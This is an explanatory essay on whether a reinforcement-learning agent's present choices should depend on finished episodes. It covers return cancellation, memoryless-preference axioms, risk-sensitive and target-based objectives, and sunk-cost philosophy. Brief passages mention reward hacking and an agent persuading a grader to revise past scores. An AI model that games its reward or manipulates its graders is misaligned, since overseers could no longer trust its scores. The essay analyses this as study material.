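# Should an AI agent's present objectives depend on completed episodes?

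## What is an episode, and how can a completed one still matter?

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a computer system to make a series of decisions by giving it numerical scores for how well it does. The system is called the agent, and everything it acts upon is called the environment. Developers use these methods to train game-playing programs, robots and, more recently, language models that write code or operate a computer on a user's behalf. Much of this training takes place in episodes, which are separate runs that each start afresh, end and receive their own score. The jobs that companies then give agents are often less separate, because later jobs may involve the same files, customers and accounts as earlier ones. This raises the question of whether the outcome of a finished job should affect what the agent tries to achieve in the next one.

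### Agents, rewards and episodes

An agent interacts with its environment in steps. At each step, the environment is in some state, such as the position of the pieces on a board or the contents of a folder. The agent picks an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, which is a single number. The agent's policy is the rule that links states to actions. In most current systems, the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts its weights (internal numerical parameters) so actions that tend to lead to more reward become more likely.

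*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, 2025) defines an episode as a single run of interaction from start to finish. For a coding agent, an episode might begin with a bug report and a fresh copy of a program and end when the agent submits a repair. The agent would earn a reward of 1 if the program then passes its tests and 0 if it fails. The episode is complete once it has ended and its score is fixed. Its length does not have to be known in advance. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) gives the example of a conversation with a chatbot, whose length depends on what the chatbot does and how the user responds. A time limit can also cut off an episode while the task is unfinished, which is called truncation and makes the score harder to interpret.

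Between episodes, the environment usually returns to a starting state, and, as Murphy notes, the agent typically resets its internal state too. The coding agent gets another fresh copy of a program and has no record of the last one. It keeps only any changes that training has made to its weights.

Some tasks, such as regulating the temperature of a chemical plant, have no natural end. Researchers call these continuing (or continual) tasks. The rewards of an endless run can add up to infinity, so theorists either discount later rewards, as explained below, or use the average reward per step.

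Episodes are also different from sessions. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on agents for long tasks, defines a session as a continuous period of contact between a user and an agent. One session can contain several episodes, and one episode can span several sessions if the system keeps its state between them. A user who closes a chat window halfway through a task has ended the session but left the episode unfinished.

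The quantity that training tries to increase is usually the return, which adds up rewards from the present step onwards. If rₜ is the reward at step t, the return from that step is

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

and the sum stops when the episode does. The symbol γ stands for the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards the later they arrive. With γ at 0.99, Murphy calculates, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps is worth 0.86 now, and the same reward after 17 steps is worth 0.84. The agent therefore does slightly better by finishing sooner. With γ at 0 only the immediate reward counts. One can also read the discount factor as a guess about survival, in which case 1 − γ is the chance that the interaction ends at the next step.

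The sum includes only future rewards. Under fairly wide conditions, leaving out the rewards that the agent has already received does not change which action is best.

### The Markov property

The standard theory makes an assumption about states that is easy to mistake for the claim that the past does not matter. It is the Markov property: given the present state and the action the agent takes, nothing further about the past would improve a prediction of the next state or the next reward. In symbols,

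P(sₜ₊₁, rₜ | sₜ, aₜ) = P(sₜ₊₁, rₜ | s₀, a₀, …, sₜ, aₜ)

where s stands for states and a for actions. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, describe the state accordingly as a bundle of information that is a "sufficient statistic" for what comes next, meaning a summary from which nothing useful is missing.

In chess, the arrangement of pieces on the board is almost a Markov state. But a player may castle only if neither the king nor the rook in question has moved earlier in the game, and the arrangement alone doesn't show whether they have. The solution is to add that fact to the state. An earlier king move then still matters to the game, but through something recorded in the present. Murphy points out that this solution is always available in principle, since one can enlarge the state until it contains the entire past sequence.

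Often the agent cannot observe the full state and has to work from its history of observations. Here too, a summary of that history may be enough. For example, an agent might choose repeatedly between two slot machines, each of which pays out at a fixed but unknown rate. After a thousand pulls, the agent needs only the number of wins and losses on each machine, since the order of the results adds no information about the rates. Murphy calls such a summary a belief state, because it encodes how probable each possible payout rate is given the results so far.

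The state has to contain enough information to predict the reward, and some rewards depend on more than the latest moment. Murphy gives an example from the video game *Minecraft*, where a researcher may want to reward an agent for shearing a sheep. A single image of the screen may not make clear whether the agent has done so. MineDojo, a set of training tasks built on the game, therefore used a scoring model that looks at a series of recent frames. Similarly, a designer who wanted today's reward to depend on yesterday's score could include yesterday's score in today's state. The Markov property would still hold, so it can't be used to decide whether a finished episode ought to count. That depends on what the designer chooses to reward and what the agent ends up aiming at.

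### Reward and objective

Reward and objective are easily confused because textbooks often describe an agent's goal as maximising reward. Here, the reward is the number that the training process assigns, and the objective is what the agent is disposed to bring about.

Suppose a coding agent has trained on thousands of episodes in which it earned a reward whenever the tests passed. It might now be disposed to make programs work, to make tests pass by whatever means, or to get a high score from whoever is scoring. If working programs, passed tests and high scores went together throughout training, all three dispositions would have produced the same behaviour and the same rewards, so we cannot tell from the record of rewards which one the agent acquired. The difference appears when the dispositions lead to different actions.

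This gap is separate from the gap between the reward and what the designer wanted. Murphy discusses the second gap as reward hacking, where an agent maximises its reward but the result is not what the user had in mind. There are also limits to what a reward can express. According to the "reward hypothesis", every goal can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a numerical reward. Abel and colleagues report a result by Bowling and others that a Markov reward can represent preferences over outcomes only if those preferences satisfy the four standard axioms of expected utility theory and a fifth condition that concerns time. The axiom of completeness, for instance, requires a definite ranking (or a tie) between any two outcomes, so such a reward cannot represent goals that treat some values as incomparable.

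The distinction also removes an ambiguity in the question about completed episodes. Past episodes influence the objective in one sense, because training on them produced it, much as a person's upbringing shapes what they care about. The open question is whether that objective also depends on past outcomes when the agent compares its current options.

### Evidence, lasting effects and value

Imagine an agent that maintains software for a company's customers. Yesterday its job was to update a billing program, but it broke one customer's configuration file, which holds the settings the program reads when it starts, and the job failed. Today its job is to add a monthly report for the same customer. Yesterday's failure could affect today's work in several ways.

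A completed episode could matter as evidence. The agent may have learned that the update script overwrites a customer's own settings without warning. If today's job involves the same script, the agent should copy the settings file first. To do this, it needs some trace of the episode, either in its weights or in notes it can read. Without such storage, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts it, "every episode is the agent's first", and mistakes repeat. The information is what matters here, since the agent would have the same reason to make a copy if it had read the same fact in a manual.

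A completed episode could also matter through its lasting effects. If nobody has repaired the file, the billing program will not start, and the monthly report will have no data. The agent then has to repair the file to do today's job, and would have to even if a power cut or another agent had damaged it. The customer may also have reacted by asking to approve every change in advance, which affects what the agent can do today. These are all facts about the present, so a sufficiently full description of the present state would include them.

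The remaining possibility is that yesterday's outcome matters as value, meaning that the outcome itself is part of the agent's present objective. Suppose an engineer restored the file overnight, the customer never noticed, and the agent already knew everything about the script that it could have learned from the failure. With nothing left to repair or learn, should the fact that yesterday went badly still affect what the agent aims at today?

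A completed episode can still affect which option an agent prefers today. Suppose the agent can build the report in a cautious way, which is certain to score 0.7, or in an ambitious way, which has a 60 per cent chance of scoring 1 and otherwise scores 0. If it wants the highest expected score today, it will choose the cautious way, since 0.7 is more than 0.6, whatever happened yesterday. But suppose it instead wants to maximise the chance that the two days' scores add up to at least 1. If yesterday scored 0, the agent will choose the ambitious way, because a score of 0.7 today would leave the total below 1. If yesterday scored 0.5, it will choose the cautious way, which guarantees a total of 1.2. Today's options and everything the agent knows about them are the same in both cases, but the agent ranks them differently because yesterday's score is different. This kind of objective is called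 history-dependent.

Some history-dependent objectives don't involve a target. An agent might aim to treat its customers equally over the year, and so give extra effort today to one it served badly yesterday. It might also treat the broken file as a wrong and feel it owes the customer something, even though the file now works. Some of these aims look more respectable than gambling to make up a shortfall, which is one reason it is hard to reach a single verdict on all history-dependent objectives.

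It is uncontroversial that a completed episode can matter as evidence and through its lasting effects. An agent that ignored these would repeat avoidable errors and misjudge its situation, whatever its objective. The dispute is about whether the value of the episode's result should also count. The three can be hard to tell apart in practice, because a real failure usually brings a lesson, some damage and a bad result together. An agent that works more carefully for a customer after a failure may be acting on any of these, and observers can find out which only by varying one while holding the others fixed.

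### Why the question is practical

In standard training, the question hardly arises, because a completed episode affects later ones only through the agent's weights. Resetting the environment removes the previous episode's lasting effects, resetting the agent clears its memory, and each episode is scored without reference to the others.

Deployment increasingly removes these barriers. In *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents*, Nijkamp, Pakhomov and colleagues (2026) observe that deployed agents still work mostly in bounded stretches, while the tasks businesses have for them last days or months. They built a system that carries an agent across the breaks through written files, and asked it to reproduce a published research result with a human checking in once a day. Over ten days, the supervising part of the system woke 211 times and had its working memory reset 47 times. The underlying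 model's weights never changed, yet early events altered later behaviour. For example, a subordinate process meant to watch a running computation stopped too soon, which can leave a machine idle. The system added a rule against this to every later set of instructions. When the fault happened again, the rule became a software guard that blocked it, and it did not recur. This was a single trial, which the researchers call an existence proof, and the system used the past failure as evidence. The trial shows that an agent's earlier runs can now affect its later ones without further training.

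Training has moved more slowly in this direction. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) reports that recent attempts to teach agents to manage their own memory by reinforcement learning often use relatively short tasks, and that the agents then struggle to use memory on long ones. The paper introduces longer training environments, but the agent's note files still last for only one episode. Training may therefore never have covered the case of an agent consulting notes from last week's job, and a score computed episode by episode does not directly determine how the agent should interpret a failure recorded in those notes.

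OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks. Staff saw failures that the company's existing tests had not captured, and OpenAI suspended access until it had built new tests and a way to monitor whole sequences of actions. The published summary attributes the added risk to the model's persistence, which gives it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. This explanation concerns the length of a run and does not address how an agent treats runs that have ended. Still, the case is a reason to doubt that behaviour observed in short, separate episodes will carry over unchanged to agents that work for weeks and keep a record of what they have done.

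## When does maximising reward make completed episodes irrelevant?

Suppose an agent works through a series of episodes, and let R(k) stand for the return it earns in episode k. While it is working on episode n, we can write its objective as a weighted sum over the whole series:

J(n) = Σₖ w(k, n) R(k)

The weight w(k, n) is how much episode k counts when the agent makes a choice in episode n. If k is smaller than n, episode k is already complete. The weights on completed episodes don't affect the agent's choices, however large they are, provided that the agent adds the scores up and can no longer change the old ones.

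### Three ways of weighting episodes

An agent might give every episode a weight of 1 to maximise its lifetime reward. It might instead give completed episodes a weight of 0 and the current and later ones a weight of 1, to maximise its total reward from now on. Or it might give the current episode a weight of 1 and all the others 0.

Consider an agent that aims for the highest lifetime total. It has finished two episodes with returns of 0.4 and 0.9 and is choosing between options a and b in episode 3. The value of option a is

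J(a) = 0.4 + 0.9 + E[R(3) + R(4) + … | a]

where E[… | a] is the expected value of what follows if the agent chooses a. The value of b is the same expression with b in place of a. To see which is better, subtract one from the other:

J(a) − J(b) = E[R(3) + R(4) + … | a] − E[R(3) + R(4) + … | b]

The 0.4 and the 0.9 appear in both values, so they cancel. This leaves the same comparison that an agent maximising only its future total would make, so the two agents make the same choice even though only one counts past rewards. If the first episode had scored 1,000 instead of 0.4, the values of both options would have risen by the same amount and the difference between them would be unchanged.

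An agent that counts only the current episode also ignores its past, but it may choose differently from an agent that counts later episodes too. Suppose the agent that maintains billing software can spend part of today's job writing tests, which lowers today's score from 1 to 0.8 and raises tomorrow's from 0.5 to 0.9. An agent that counts both episodes will write the tests because the total rises from 1.5 to 1.7, while an agent that counts only today's will not. An observer who sees an agent neglect later work can therefore infer something about how it weights future episodes, but can't tell from this whether it counts past ones.

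The weights need not be 0 or 1. With a discount factor γ, an agent could weight episode k by γᵏ, counting from the first episode, or by γᵏ⁻ⁿ, counting from the present episode n. The first weight is γⁿ times the second. Since γⁿ is the same positive number for every remaining episode, both weightings rank the agent's options in the same order.

### What the cancellation requires

Past scores cancel out when an agent maximises its total, because they add the same amount to every option. They can matter if the agent combines its scores in another way. Suppose it wants its worst score to be as high as possible. If it has already scored 0.2, it has no reason to prefer 0.9 to 0.3 today, because its worst score will be 0.2 either way. If its worst score so far were 0.8, it would have a strong reason to prefer 0.9.

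Adding scores is sufficient to make completed episodes irrelevant, but it is not necessary. An agent that maximised the product of its scores would also ignore them if every score was above zero, because the earlier scores would multiply the value of each option by the same positive number.

The agent must also be unable to change the scores of completed episodes. If it could persuade a grader to revise the score for episode 1, R(1) might be 0.4 under option a and 0.9 under option b, and the two terms would no longer cancel. An agent maximising its lifetime total would then have a reason to seek the revision, while an agent maximising only its total from now on would not. The agent does not need to know its old scores, because even an unknown amount cancels if it is the same whichever option the agent takes.

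The cancellation removes only the completed episode's score. The expectations, which remain in the formula, still reflect the episode's lessons and lasting effects.

### Rewards that depend on the time

A reward is time-indexed when its size depends on both what happens and when. Suppose a finished report earns 10 if the agent delivers it by noon and 4 if later, and that spending an hour checking the figures first adds 2. At ten o'clock the agent should check, because it will earn 12 instead of 10. At half past eleven it should deliver at once, because checking would take it past noon and earn it 6 instead of 10. At one o'clock it should check, because it will earn 6 instead of 4.

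The draft in the agent's folder is the same at all three times. A policy that maps each state to an action cannot give different actions for the same state, so the state has to include the time. For a series of episodes, the time might be the number of episodes completed or the number remaining.

Past scores remain irrelevant when the agent takes the time into account. Two agents that reach half past eleven with the same draft should both deliver it, even if one scored well that morning and the other scored badly. An earlier job that overran leaves less time for the present one, but the clock already shows this lasting effect.

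### Which assumption removes the past

The weighted sum requires numerical scores. Decision theorists start instead with an agent's preferences and work out what conditions these must meet for a sum of rewards to represent them. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) starts with preferences over whole histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and over lotteries that yield different histories with known probabilities.

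The first four axioms are those of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Completeness requires the agent to prefer one of any two options or rank them equally, and transitivity rules out cycles. Independence requires that if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a coin toss between A and C to the same toss between B and C. Continuity requires that when B ranks between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B. Preferences that meet all four axioms can be represented by a utility function u whose expected value the agent maximises.

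None of these axioms makes the past irrelevant, because each history counts as a single outcome and the agent may rank histories in any order. One can still define a reward for each step, as the change in utility that the step brings about:

r(x; h) = u(h·x) − u(h)

Here h is the history so far, x is the new step and h·x is the history with x added. These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history, as required. But the reward for a given step depends on everything before it, so the dependence on the past has only moved from the preferences to the reward. Bowling and colleagues point out that calculating such a reward may require remembering the whole history.

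Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, identify the missing condition as memorylessness. Let τ be a finished sequence of steps that ends in some state, and let L and M be two lotteries over what might follow from that state. Memorylessness requires that

τ followed by L is at least as good as τ followed by M if and only if L is at least as good as M.

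Putting a past in front of two futures must never change their order. Together with the four axioms, this gives utility a simple form:

u(x·τ′) = r(x) + m(x)u(τ′)

where x is a step, τ′ is whatever comes after it, r(x) is an ordinary reward that depends only on the step, and m(x) is a positive multiplier. For an agent that has already completed τ, the expected utility of a plan is u(τ) + m(τ)E[u(τ′)]. The term u(τ) is a constant and cancels, as it did in the weighted sum. The multiplier m(τ) is also fixed by now, and since it is positive it cannot reverse the ranking of the futures. A completed episode can therefore raise or lower the stakes of what follows without affecting which option is best.

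Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh need a stronger condition, called additivity, to get the plain sum of rewards, because it fixes every multiplier at 1. Memorylessness concerns futures that follow the same past, while additivity also lets one past be swapped for another inside a larger lottery without changing the agent's preferences. Additivity matters when an agent plans ahead and compares sequences that begin differently, but an agent needs only memorylessness to choose well after a finished episode.

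Bowling and colleagues reach nearly the same place with the fifth condition mentioned in the previous section, which they call temporal γ-indifference. Translated into utilities, it requires

u(x·A) − u(x·B) = γ(x)[u(A) − u(B)]

for any step x and any lotteries A and B. Placing x in front of two futures shrinks the gap between them by the factor γ(x), which lies between 0 and 1. The authors prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when a Markov reward and a discount factor that may vary from step to step can represent them. If γ(x) is 0 at the end of an episode, everything after that point has no weight from the viewpoint of the episode's start, which corresponds to an agent that counts only the current episode.

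They also give a small example of a preference that breaks the axiom. An agent passes through two states and can take action A or B in each. The designer wants it to take a different action in each state, so A then B and B then A are equally acceptable. A step-by-step reward can make one of these sequences the best, for instance by rewarding A in the first state and B in the second. But the better second action depends on what the agent did first, so no reward based only on the latest step can rank both acceptable sequences above both unacceptable ones.

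In *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Pitis assumes "Markov preference" before stating the first of seven axioms. Under this assumption, an agent's preferences over what it might do from a given state do not depend on the time or on how it reached that state. Pitis gives several reasons for the assumption, one of which is that designers often build agents this way. An assumption made for that reason describes the agent, but does not show that a well-designed agent ought to ignore its past.

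More recent work has not overturned these results. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, restate the theorem of Bowling and colleagues and stress that it depends on modelling choices that could have been different. One such choice is to prefer one policy to another if its outcomes are always preferred from some point on.

### An agent with a target

Suppose an agent has finished two jobs, and job 3 offers a choice between a sure reward of 6 and an even chance of 10 or 1. The gamble is worth 5.5 on average, so an agent that maximises expected total reward takes the sure 6. This choice raises its expected total by 0.5 whether the first two jobs gave 11 (17 instead of 16.5) or 15 (21 instead of 20.5).

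Now suppose the agent wants to maximise its chance of totalling at least 20. After 11, it gambles, because the sure 6 would leave it at 17 and certain to fail, while the gamble gives it an even chance of reaching 21. After 15, it takes the sure 6, which guarantees success at 21, because the gamble could leave it at 16.

| Total from jobs 1 and 2 | Chance of reaching 20 with the sure 6 | Chance with the gamble | Choice |
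|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10 | 0 | 0 | Indifferent |
| 10 to just under 14 | 0 | 1/2 | Gamble |
| 14 to just under 19 | 1 | 1/2 | Sure 6 |
| 19 or more | 1 | 1 | Indifferent |

This agent is rational by von Neumann and Morgenstern's standards, because it maximises expected utility, with a utility of 1 for histories that reach 20 and 0 for the rest. But it violates memorylessness, because the total from the first two jobs can reverse its ranking of the two options in job 3. If we reward each step by the change in utility, 6 points earn a reward of 1 after a total of 15 but 0 after a total of 11.

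The agent's gamble after 11 is the right choice if a customer pays only when the three jobs together reach 20. If nothing happens at 20, the agent gives up half a point on average for no benefit.

### Attitudes to risk

Reaching a target total is an extreme case of a risk-sensitive objective, which depends on the spread of possible totals as well as their average. Under many such objectives, past scores can affect present choices even without a target.

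Suppose an agent maximises the expected logarithm of its total, so that each extra point matters less the more it already has. This time job 3 offers a sure 5 or the same even chance of 10 or 1. An agent with C points prefers the sure option when (C + 5)² is greater than (C + 10)(C + 1), that is, when C is below 15. With 11 points it takes the sure 5, since 256 is more than 252. With 20 points it gambles, since 625 is less than 630. A higher total makes this agent more willing to gamble, whereas the agent with a target of 20 became more cautious when its total rose from 11 to 15.

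Bowling and colleagues give an example of an agent that penalises variance in its total reward. The agent first receives 0 or 1 at random, then chooses whether to receive 0 or 1 next. If the odds are even, always choosing 1 gives an average total of 1.5 with a variance of 0.25, while choosing the opposite of the first reward always gives a total of 1. An agent that subtracts more than twice the variance from the average will therefore plan to choose the opposite, so its second choice will depend on its first reward. This holds only if the agent sticks to its plan. Once it knows the first reward, neither option carries any risk, so an agent that recalculated at that point would always choose 1.

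Exponential utility is an exception. An agent with this utility evaluates an uncertain score X by the formula

U(X) = (1/λ) log E[exp(λX)]

where log is the natural logarithm and λ expresses its attitude to risk. A positive λ makes the agent seek risk and a negative λ makes it avoid risk. As λ approaches 0, U approaches the ordinary average. If the agent already has C points, then

U(C + X) = (1/λ) log(exp(λC) E[exp(λX)]) = C + U(X)

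and C is once again a constant that cancels. With λ at 0.1, the even chance of 10 or 1 is worth 6.48 to the agent, so it gambles in preference to a sure 6 whether its earlier jobs gave 11 or 15. With λ at −0.1 the gamble is worth 4.52, and the agent takes the sure 6 in both cases. It cares about risk, but its past scores do not change how much.

Exponential utility also shows why memorylessness is weaker than additivity. If the utility of a total x is (exp(λx) − 1)/λ, then the utility of C + x equals the utility of C plus exp(λC) times the utility of x. This is the form Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh derive, with exp(λC) as the multiplier. The multiplier is positive but generally not 1, so the agent's preferences are memoryless but not additive.

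Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, show how narrow the exception is. They study which objectives dynamic programming can optimise exactly in problems with a fixed number of steps and no discounting. Dynamic programming works backwards from the last step, finding the best action in each state. Among expected utilities, only linear and exponential ones can be optimised this way, even by methods that track the full distribution of returns rather than just the average. This fits the cancellation argument, because working backwards requires the best action to be the same whatever reward the agent has accumulated, and linear and exponential functions are the only increasing ones that keep their ranking of gambles when any constant is added to the total.

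The exception has uses in finance. *Portfolio Optimization under Fast and Slow Latent Mean-Reverting and Momentum Drift* (2026) derives an investment rule for exponential utility that depends on time and the state of the market but not on the investor's accumulated wealth.

Discounting makes the agent's choice depend on how many jobs it has completed, because later scores shrink while λ stays the same. Its past scores still cancel out. If each job counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before, the agent's effective λ ten jobs later is 0.1 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.035. The gamble that was worth 6.48 is now worth about 5.85 in that job's points, so the agent switches to the sure 6. *Risk-Sensitive Dividend Problems* (2013), which models an insurer with exponential utility, therefore adds a component to the state that tracks how the discount changes over time. The discounted case has been studied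 relatively little, according to *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility* (2026).

### Adding the running total to the state

For other objectives, designers can keep the standard methods by giving the agent a record of what it has earned. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, call this record the stock and credit it to Bäuerle and Ott (2011). If c is the stock and r the reward, the update after each step is

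cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ + rₜ₊₁)/γ

Without discounting, γ is 1 and the stock is its starting value plus all the rewards so far. With discounting, the division converts old rewards into present units. At a γ of 0.9, a reward of 9 one step ago contributes as much to the entire return as a reward of 10 now, so it enters the stock as 10. At every step, the stock plus the future return is proportional to the starting stock plus the entire return. For a suitable objective, an agent can therefore control the second sum by controlling the first.

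The target of 20 fits this scheme if the stock starts at −20 and the agent wants to finish at 0 or above. After two jobs that gave a total of 11, the stock is −9, and after two that gave a total of 15, it is −5. A policy based on the current job and the stock can gamble at −9 and play safe at −5 without any other memory of the first two jobs, such as whether the 11 came from 5 and 6 or from 10 and 1. *Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion* (2025) similarly includes the distance to a threshold in the state, and sets the final value to 1 or 0 depending on which side of the threshold the run ends on.

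Because the designer chooses the starting stock, one policy can serve many goals. Ávila Pires and colleagues trained a single agent on the video game *Pong* and used the stock to specify the final score they wanted. The agent could produce a range of scores instead of always winning by as much as possible. Bäuerle and Ott's original purpose was to optimise conditional value at risk, the average result over a chosen share of the worst cases, such as the worst 10 per cent.

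Summarising the past in this way goes back to at least 1977, according to the survey *Risk-averse autonomous systems* (2021), and is still in use. *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) tracks accumulated cost in the state, and *Risk Aversion in Finite Markov Decision Processes Using Total Cost Criteria* (2016) tracks both accumulated cost and the current stage.

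Some agents need a summary other than a running total. An agent that wants to treat its customers equally, for example, needs a separate total for each one. In his 2019 paper, Pitis describes a general method of grouping together all histories that end in the same state and lead to the same ranking of what the agent might do next. Each group becomes a state of its own. For an agent that maximises the sum, all histories ending in a given state form one group. For the agent with a target of 20, facing only job 3, the groups correspond to the rows of the table above, except that the two rows where the agent is indifferent form a single group.

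Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, develops a related method for problems with a fixed number of steps and preferences that may depend on the entire past. His stricter test merges two histories only if the agent is indifferent between them whenever the same plan follows both, and they remain equivalent after any further step that they share. He proves that, under certain conditions, this gives the smallest memory with which one can evaluate the agent's preferences step by step. Because the method preserves how good each history is as well as what to do next, it can separate histories after which the agent would act identically. For example, it separates having earned 15 from having earned 11 if the agent prefers to have earned 15.

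Once the stock is part of the state, the agent's preferences can satisfy memorylessness again, because the enlarged state contains everything that matters. This changes the description of the problem, but the finished jobs still affect what the agent does in job 3.

### Objectives with different discount rates

In the cases so far, dependence on the past has come from an unusual objective, such as a target or an aversion to risk. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, shows that it can also arise when a designer combines two ordinary objectives.

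In his example, an agent chooses at each step between work and play. Play gives a reward of 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, so future play counts for little. Work gives 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. The agent values a plan by adding the two discounted sums. Playing for ever is worth 1.00, working for ever 3.00, playing once and then working for ever 3.20, and playing twice and then working for ever 3.18. The best plan is therefore to play today and work from tomorrow. But if the agent repeats the calculation each day, it will always decide to play that day and start work the next, so it will end up playing for ever, the worst of the four plans.

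Pitis proves that this is a general problem. He requires the combined preference to obey the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, to be dynamically consistent (the agent's preferences today about tomorrow's actions match its preferences tomorrow), and to be indifferent between two prospects whenever every component objective is. With two further technical conditions, no such preference exists if the components may have different discount rates.

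The proof uses a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which implies that the combined value must be a weighted sum of the component values, with weights w₁ and w₂ that are the same in every state. From today's perspective, the first objective's value tomorrow is multiplied by its discount factor γ₁, and the second's by γ₂. Tomorrow's agent will therefore agree with today's only if it uses weights in the ratio w₁γ₁ to w₂γ₂. Because the weights are fixed, this ratio must equal w₁ to w₂, which is possible only if γ₁ and γ₂ are equal.

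Pitis's solution is to multiply each objective's weight by that objective's discount factor at every step. After the first day of play, the weight on play is 0.5 and the weight on work is 0.9. Working from now on is worth 0.9 × 3.00 = 2.70. Playing once more before working is worth 0.25 + 2.43 = 2.68, so the agent works. These are the original values of 3.20 and 3.18 minus the 0.5 that the agent has already received. That 0.5 was part of both values, so it cancels, as a completed reward should. The agent needs to store only one extra number for each objective.

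Pitis calls the resulting rewards non-Markovian because they depend on more than the original state. In his example, the only extra information they depend on is how much time has passed. With constant discount factors, the weights after n steps are 0.5ⁿ and 0.9ⁿ, whether the agent worked or played and however well it did. The weights depend on what the agent did only if the discount factors vary with states or actions, as his general theorem allows.

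The drawback of this solution is that the agent's preferences at the first moment govern everything that follows. The agent plays once and then works for ever, although a fresh calculation at each later moment would favour some play. Pitis therefore proposes "historical discounting", which gradually replaces the inherited weights with current ones. A number η between 0 and 1 sets how long the old weights last.

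He tests this in a case where the agent's preferences shift over the first ten steps towards occasional play, which is rewarding only after a stretch without play. He values each plan by the standards of the first step. With η at 1, the original preferences never fade, and the agent plays once and works for ever, which is worth 3.200. With η at 0, it plays for five steps and then on every tenth step, which is worth 2.635. With η at 0.9, it plays once, works for 14 steps and then plays on every tenth step, which is worth 3.105. This last plan keeps most of the value to the first decision-maker, even though later preferences eventually take over. The axioms do not determine η, so a designer using this method has to decide how long earlier preferences should keep their influence.

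## Can a finished event give a reason to act now?

The proofs about memoryless preferences do not settle whether an agent whose preferences are not memoryless is making a mistake. Philosophers have approached that question through ordinary human cases, such as an unwanted opera ticket or a promise to someone who has since died. They ask whether there are past-directed reasons, meaning reasons to act now that rest on a past event itself and would remain if we set aside its effects on the future. Kauppinen (2020), in *Prudence, Sunk Costs, and the Temporally Extended Self*, defends such reasons in matters of self-interest, after setting aside the past's lasting effects and its use as evidence.

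### Sunk costs

A sunk cost is a cost that can no longer be recovered. Economics and business textbooks teach that such costs should not influence a decision, and they call letting them do so the sunk cost fallacy. Steele (1996) derives this rule from the idea of opportunity cost, which defines the cost of an action as the benefits you give up by not taking the next best option. You cannot give up money you have already spent, so it is not a cost of anything you might do now.

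Doody (2020), in *The Sunk Cost “Fallacy” Is Not a Fallacy*, uses the example of an opera ticket. You paid $100 for it two weeks ago and cannot return it or pass it on. Tonight you would rather stay at home, and if you had found the ticket in the street, you would do so without hesitation. The outcome you would like best, staying at home with the $100, is no longer available. Both remaining outcomes include the loss, so it cancels when you compare them, as a past reward does. People who go to the opera anyway, because they paid, are "honouring" the sunk cost, a neutral phrase Doody takes from the philosopher Robert Nozick.

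The comparison with the found ticket works only if everything else stays the same. Suppose you still want to see the opera, and a ticket at the door would cost $1,000. You would stay at home if you didn't already have a ticket, but this doesn't show that you are honouring a sunk cost, because the earlier purchase has changed the price you face tonight. The right comparison is with someone who has the same options from now on but a different past. As Doody notes, honouring sunk costs therefore appears to violate separability, the condition that the ranking of the options still open does not depend on what is already settled.

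It is harder to say why counting sunk costs would be irrational. In Kauppinen's example, you have paid $120 to see a band called Televisionhead when someone gives you a free ticket for a band you like more, playing on the same night. You might prefer the second band's show considered alone, but still prefer seeing Televisionhead and using the ticket you bought over seeing the other band and wasting that ticket. These preferences are consistent, and standard decision theory requires only consistency.

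Kauppinen still thinks the choice is irrational, but he has to add a claim about value to explain why. Following the philosopher John Broome, he holds that it is irrational to prefer one option to another unless they differ in some way that is good or bad. He sees no such difference here, because using the Televisionhead ticket does not make buying it a noticeably better investment. On this view, the rule against honouring sunk costs depends on whether anything you do now can make a past investment better or worse.

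### Useful habits and flattering stories

In *The Nature of Rationality* (1993), Nozick defended the habit of honouring sunk costs by pointing to its uses. An essay from the Prindle Institute (2022) describes someone who expects to be tempted on Saturday to skip a concert. If they know they tend to honour sunk costs, they can buy a ticket on Friday to make themselves more likely to go. They can also show the ticket to a doubtful friend as evidence that they will be there. Marginal Revolution's *When is it rational to honor sunk costs?* (2004) reports that Nozick also thought the habit would make people more careful about what they take on, because they would expect to finish whatever they start.

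All of these benefits lie in the future, so they are reasons for having the habit and do not show that the lost money is itself a reason to go to the concert. Doody reports that Steele criticised Nozick largely on this ground. The benefits are also unreliable. Weatherson (2004), in *Sunk Costs*, compares them with a trick in the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window may win, but the trick becomes a very bad strategy if circumstances change.

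Doody's defence starts from cases in which people feel little or no pull to get value from money that is already gone. Nobody burns down their house to get some value from their fire insurance. Someone who rents an expensive raincoat for a camping trip does not want to wear it in the sunshine. If an opera clerk changing your $1,000 bill mistakenly gave you nine $100 bills and a ticket, you would be $100 poorer but would feel little pressure to attend.

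Doody explains the difference with what he calls diachronic misfortune. You suffer it when your decisions lead to an outcome you consider worse than one you could have reached by choosing differently earlier. It can happen to rational people, since a sensible bet can lose. If you buy an opera ticket and stay at home, your misfortune is obvious, but if you go, you can hide it, because for all anyone can tell you always wanted to go. Wearing the raincoat wouldn't hide your misfortune, because everyone can see that it isn't raining.

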